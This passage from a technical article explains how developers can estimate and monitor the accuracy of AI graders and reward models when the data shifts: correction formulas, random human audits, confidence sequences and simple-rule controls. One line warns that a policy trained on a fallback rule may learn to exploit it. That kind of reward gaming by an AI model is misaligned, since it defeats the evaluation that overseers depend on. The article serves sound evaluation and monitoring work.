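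Garg and colleagues also proved that no such method can work for every kind of shift. Unlabelled data show which inputs occur but not which verdicts are right, so every estimate needs an assumption about how inputs relate to correct verdicts. Under covariate shift, the developer can reweight the labelled data if they include every kind of new input. Suppose an evaluator is right on 90% of everyday questions and 60% of medical ones. When the medical share rises from 20% to 50%, its accuracy falls from 84% to 75%, and reweighting predicts this correctly. But if a change of policy also reduces its accuracy on medical questions to 40%, its true overall accuracy is 65%. The unlabelled inputs are identical in both cases, so the estimate remains 75%.

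Another common assumption, *label shift*, suits AI graders that mark responses right or wrong. It holds that the share of right responses may change, but that right responses still look like earlier right ones and wrong responses like earlier wrong ones. The grader's error rates then stay the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to estimate them from a set of human-labelled responses. *Sensitivity* is the share of right responses that the grader accepts, and *specificity* is the share of wrong ones that it rejects. If the grader accepts a share p of new responses, the corrected success rate is

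(p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 80% and an acceptance rate of 62%, this gives 60%.

The correction can fail when the responses come from a new agent. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges of web agents, whose sensitivity was 84% to 88% on the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% on the longest. Suppose a new agent also succeeds 60% of the time but produces longer runs, on which the grader's sensitivity is 60%. The grader accepts 44% of its runs, and the old correction lowers this estimate to 34%. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, the correction was off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked them correctly in 250 repetitions.

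With three judges, a developer can in theory work out each judge's error rates without labels, from the judges' pattern of agreement. This requires the judges' errors to be independent among runs of the same kind with the same correct label, which Kohli's results make implausible. A label-free method of this type was right on 70.7% of the questions when applied to the nine judges, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote. In Ameur and colleagues' simulations, the average error of the three-judge estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points as the judges' errors became more dependent.

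Having people label a small random sample of runs avoids these assumptions. Suppose a grader accepts 70% of 1,000 runs, and people check 100 of them chosen at random. In that sample, the grader wrongly accepted 14 runs and wrongly rejected 6. It therefore overstates success by about 8 points, and the corrected estimate is 62%, with a standard error of about 4 points. Because the sample is random, this works however poor the grader is, though a worse grader makes the estimate less precise. In Ameur and colleagues' study, a random audit of 10% of runs kept the average error below 1 point even when the judges shared many mistakes.

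Checking the results continually also makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable, because a 95% interval has 95% coverage only at a time fixed in advance. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated the interval after each of 3,000 runs, it contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of their simulations. *Confidence sequences*, which are wider intervals designed for continuous checking, did so in 99.5%. The sequences' guarantee assumes that the agent doesn't change, so monitoring must restart after an update.

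### A simple rule as a running control

Scoring every pair of responses with a fixed simple rule alongside the learned evaluator takes almost no extra compute. If each pair has one better response, exactly one scorer is right whenever the two disagree. So if they disagree on a share D of the pairs, their average accuracy cannot exceed 1 − D/2, whatever kind of shift has occurred. With disagreement on 40% of the pairs, for example, it is at most 80%. A rise in D is therefore a warning that requires no labels, although it doesn't show which scorer has become worse.

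Labels on the disputed pairs can show which is better. Suppose that the evaluator and the rule disagree on 80 of 200 new pairs, and that people label only those 80. The rule is right on 50 and the evaluator on 30. If they were equally accurate, we would expect about 40 each. McNemar's test measures how surprising the difference is:

(50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 400 / 80 = 5.0

The p-value is about 0.025, so a split at least this uneven would occur by chance in about one sample in 40. The rule leads by 20 of the 200 pairs, or 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 19 points. This is fairly good evidence that the rule is better on the new data, but the size of its advantage remains uncertain.

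The two scorers are either both right or both wrong on each of the other 120 pairs, so these pairs affect each scorer's accuracy but not the comparison between them.

| Agreed pairs on which both are right | Accuracy of the rule | Accuracy of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 120 of 120 | 85% | 75% |
| 90 of 120 | 70% | 60% |
| 60 of 120 | 55% | 45% |

The rule leads by 10 points in every row, but in the last row it is barely better than guessing. A developer who labelled only the disputed pairs could not tell these cases apart, because they would miss every error that the two scorers share. Labelling a random 40 of the agreed pairs as well gives a rough estimate of those shared errors, with 120 labels in total instead of 200.

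The control works best if the rule and the evaluator make different mistakes. Length is a poor control for a reward model that relies on length, because the two will often be wrong together. A check of the final answer or the output language uses different information. Neither Kohli nor Afrin and Shihab included a simple rule in their panels, so it is unclear how much more independent such a rule is than another AI judge.

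Repeating the test produces false alarms. If the two scorers are equally accurate, a weekly test at the 5% level will report a difference two or three times a year. Small samples can miss real differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 60–40 split, the test needs about 200 labelled disagreements.

### After an alarm

An alarm about unfamiliar input is a reason to gather labels before changing anything, since the simple rule may be doing even worse on the same input. Ameur and colleagues worked out that the ideal plan is to check more of the responses whose outcome is uncertain, while giving every response some minimum chance of a check so that confident mistakes can be found. In their simulations, purely random checks gave a variance only about 8% higher than the ideal plan, so a developer loses little by choosing at random.

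The same labels can help repair the evaluator, as 1,000 biomedical judgements did for COMET. For agents, a few dozen labelled runs per task may be enough. Gill and colleagues fitted simple classifiers to about 33 runs of each new task, and the best reached an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.95, depending on the benchmark and the agent. On benchmarks covered in its training, their learned scorer needed only two successes and two failures to match the best simple classifier given eight of each.

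Falling back on the rule makes sense if it beats the learned evaluator on labelled examples and is accurate enough in absolute terms. The switch need not apply everywhere. At WMT25, for example, a developer could have used chrF to rank translations into Egyptian Arabic and kept a learned scorer for other languages. If the evaluator supplies rewards for training, pausing training and returning to an earlier version of the policy is safer than switching, because the policy may learn to exploit the rule too.

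When neither scorer is good enough, the remaining option is to refer cases to people, which can take a lot of human work. If Kohli's panel had referred every question on which any judge dissented, people would have answered 68% of all questions, and 9.1% of the remaining verdicts would still have been wrong. *Wrong Together* examines a milder policy that refers only the most disputed fifth of comparisons.

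A scorer can more easily abstain when the true outcome will soon be known. Gill and colleagues used their scorer to stop an agent's training runs early, but only when the predicted chance of success was very high or very low. Runs with less certain predictions continued to the end and received their real result. Stopping early reduced training computation by up to 47.3%, with about the same final performance.
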